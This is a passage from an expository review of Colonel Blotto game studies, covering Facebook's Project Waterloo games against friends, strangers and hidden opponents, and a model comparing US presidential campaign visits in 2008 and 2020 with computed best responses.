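The equal splitters in the third tournament help explain the difference. A player with eight strong states can beat them by a wider margin than a player with five, but the margin doesn't affect who wins the match.

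Montero and colleagues show with an example how far the two measures can diverge. Each player divides five units over one field worth two votes and three fields worth one vote each. If the opponent's amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 on the two-vote field and anything from 0 to 2 on each one-vote field, a player who puts three units on the two-vote field and two on a one-vote field wins 2.5 of the five votes on average. That is exactly half the votes, but the player wins the match 75% of the time.

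Using a regression, Dagaev and colleagues also found that people with five strong states earned 34 to 44 more points than people with one, depending on the tournament. Groups with six, seven or eight strong states did not differ significantly from those with one. These points appear to be the prize points for the overall ranking, which go only to the top 100 places, and not points from matches. The regression implies an average of about 25 points per entrant in the first tournament, which is close to the average prize of 27 and far below the average score from matches, which must have been 102. The regression is therefore better evidence about who finished near the top than about how many matches a typical entrant won.

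It also doesn't test the claim that success requires some trips to the weak states, because the group with five strong states includes anyone who left the other four empty.

### Friends, strangers and hidden opponents on Facebook

Players in the 2025 tournaments knew little about their opponents, but players of Project Waterloo, a Blotto game on Facebook, could choose to play people they knew. *Colonel Blotto On Facebook* (2012), by Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues, reports 1,883 games between 632 players. An earlier paper by Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues, *Behavioral Game Theory on Online Social Networks*, gives the same number of games but 685 players.

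Each player divided 100 troops over five fields, and whoever won more fields won the game. One player started a game by choosing an allocation and sending a challenge. The other player responded without seeing the allocation. Players could challenge three kinds of opponents:

- a Facebook friend (524 games)
- a stranger from a list that showed names, pictures and rankings (332 games)
- a random opponent whose identity stayed hidden from the challenger (1,027 games)

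The table shows how many fields players reinforced with more than 20 troops:

| Reinforced fields | Against hidden opponents | Against friends | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 5.5% |

The percentages for hidden opponents and friends cover one allocation per game, presumably the challenger's, while the last column covers both players in every game, so it isn't an average of the other two. If those are the challengers' allocations, about 65% of the remaining allocations, most of which came from players responding to a challenge, reinforced three fields, and only 4% were equal splits. Responders therefore seem to have played quite differently from challengers.

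Challengers were less than half as likely to choose the equal split against a friend as against a hidden opponent. They won 51% of games against friends, 48% against strangers and 38% against hidden opponents. These differences are in the direction one would expect if people use what they know about an opponent.

But players chose their own opponents, so the comparison could reflect who played whom. For example, newcomers may have started with the random option, and challengers may have picked friends they expected to beat. Kohli and colleagues partly address this by looking only at people who had challenged all three kinds of opponents. These people averaged 53% against friends and 41% against hidden opponents, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. This restriction rules out the possibility that the gap arose because different people played different kinds of opponents,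 but not that challengers picked friends who were easy to beat.

Kohli and colleagues point out that friends were also more likely to play each other repeatedly. A player could therefore learn from earlier games against the same person. That would still mean players adjust to their opponents, but it would not show that they reason about friends differently before playing them.

### How much it helps to know the opponent

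Some of the most common allocations on Facebook beat each other in a cycle, so the best choice depends heavily on who else is playing. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* examines three of them, with the fields in random order:

- 33-33-32-1-1 always beats the equal split.
- The equal split always beats 35-35-10-10-10.
- 35-35-10-10-10 beats 33-33-32-1-1 nine times out of ten.

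The third result depends on where the 1s fall. The player with two 35s wins both of those fields and needs one more, which they get if one of their 10s meets a 1. They miss out only if both 1s are on the same fields as the 35s, which happens one time in ten.

Players used the equal split 235 times, compared with 97 times for 33-33-32-1-1 and 58 times for 35-35-10-10-10. Against opponents who use only these three allocations in those proportions, 33-33-32-1-1 wins 74% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The equal split wins 45% and 35-35-10-10-10 wins 30%. If players copied the most successful allocation, 33-33-32-1-1 would become more common, and 35-35-10-10-10 would then win more often. In an equilibrium with only these three allocations, players would use the equal split 29% of the time and each of the others 36% of the time.

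People used the equal split far more often than that, so an opponent who noticed could have taken advantage. However, the three allocations make up only about a tenth of all the allocations people played, and the full game offers many other responses.

### A majority of five and a majority of nine

Project Waterloo also provides a check on interpreting five strong states as level 4. Reinforcing three of the five fields, the smallest majority, was by far the most common choice. Starting from the equal split, a player would reach four reinforced fields after one step and three after two.

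Players in both games may have concentrated on the smallest majority of fields, which is a simpler explanation of the results than a difference in how far they reasoned. If the number of strong fields measured steps of reasoning, the typical player would have taken two steps on Facebook and four in the election game. Almost nobody on Facebook would have stopped after one step, since only 5.5% of allocations reinforced four fields. The comparison doesn't prove the majority explanation, because the two groups of players were different.

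The most successful allocations on Facebook also resemble those in the election game. The best, 36-35-24-3-2, beat 74% of the allocations that people used. It concentrates troops on three fields and puts a few on each of the other two. Players used it only once. The most common allocation was 34-33-33-0-0, which players used 271 times. It leaves two fields empty, so an opponent can win either of them with a single troop.

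### Whether Facebook players improved with experience

People who played more games on Facebook won a larger share of them. This could mean that players learned, but people who won early may also have been more likely to continue. The ranking system gave players another reason to keep playing. A player's rating was their wins plus half their draws, divided by the number of games plus ten, times 100. A player who won half their games, with no draws, would have a rating of 25 after ten games and 45 after 90.

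To separate learning from selection, a researcher would need to compare each player's early games with their later ones. Kohli and colleagues leave how people change their strategies with experience to future work. Most people also played too few games to show much learning, with an average of about six each. Opponents' learning would complicate the comparison too, since a player could improve and still win no more often if everyone else also improved.

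### Campaign visits in 2008 and 2020

Presidential campaigns have far more at stake than Facebook players, and professionals plan their allocations. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto* (Valles and Beaglehole, 2024) compares the visits US campaigns made with computed best responses.

The 2008 analysis covers nine states that at least one party considered a battleground. The Republican candidates made 114 visits to these states, and the Democrats made 98. The 2020 analysis covers eight states that each side visited at least twice. Donald Trump and Mike Pence made 61 visits to these states, and Joe Biden and Kamala Harris made 45.

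In their model, if one side makes x visits to a state and the other makes y, each undecided voter there chooses the first side with probability x/(x + y). Whoever gets more of the undecided voters wins the state and its electoral votes, so a candidate can visit a state more often and still lose it. Campaigns try to win as many electoral votes as possible on average.

Valles and Beaglehole kept one side's actual visits fixed and simulated the other side learning a response over 100,000 rounds. Against the Republicans' visits in 2008, the computed Democratic response concentrated on four of the nine states, including three of the four with the most electoral votes, and almost ignored the rest. The computed Republican response also tended to give up less valuable states. In 2020, the computed Democratic response exceeded the Republicans' visits in five of the eight states and nearly abandoned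 the other three. The Republicans didn't need to give up any states, because they had enough visits to outnumber the Democrats' visits in all eight.

The campaigns spread their visits more widely than these responses do. The computed responses use the opponent's final visits, which neither campaign knew in advance, so the difference doesn't show that the campaigns made a mistake. Even a campaign that followed an equilibrium strategy could look exploitable afterwards, because its actual visits are only one of the allocations that strategy could have produced.

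The 2020 comparison also can't show whether the campaigns gave up too few states, because Valles and Beaglehole included only states that both sides had visited at least twice. This excluded any state that either campaign had given up almost completely.

### What campaign data leave out

An experimenter sets the value of each field and the resources each player has, but a researcher studying an election has to estimate both. Valles and Beaglehole measure a state's value by its electoral votes and assume that the number of undecided voters is proportional to them. A campaign may instead care most about the states likely to decide the election. It may also want to win a majority of electoral votes rather than as many as possible, just as a Blotto player may want to win the match rather than as many fields as possible.

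The assumed number of undecided voters also matters. Suppose one side makes ten visits to a state and the other makes eight. With 20 undecided voters, the first side wins the state 69% of the time. With 1,000, it wins more than 99.9% of the time. A small lead in visits helps much more when there are more undecided voters, so the best response may be different.

Valles and Beaglehole describe a rule that Brams and Davis proposed in 1974, which allocates campaign resources in proportion to a state's electoral votes raised to the power of 3/2. A state with four times as many votes as another would get eight times the resources. Data from several elections seemed to support the rule, but Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook argued in 1975 that the candidates in 1960 and 1968 had favored close states rather than large ones. When many large states are also close, it is hard to tell from visits alone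 which of the two candidates favor.

The budget is no easier to observe. Besides visits, campaigns spend resources on advertising and local staff. A state with few visits may receive a lot of advertising, and one visit may take much more time and travel than another. The total isn't fixed in advance either, since a campaign can raise more money or send its candidates out more often.

Most importantly for testing whether campaigns best respond, researchers don't observe what each campaign expected the other to do. Campaigns also choose their visits over months rather than all at once. They follow polls and can react to each other, so a visit to Ohio might be a response to an opponent's visit, a new poll, or both. Researchers can't tell which from the total number of visits to each state. Even the date of each visit wouldn't be enough if both campaigns were reacting to the same polls.
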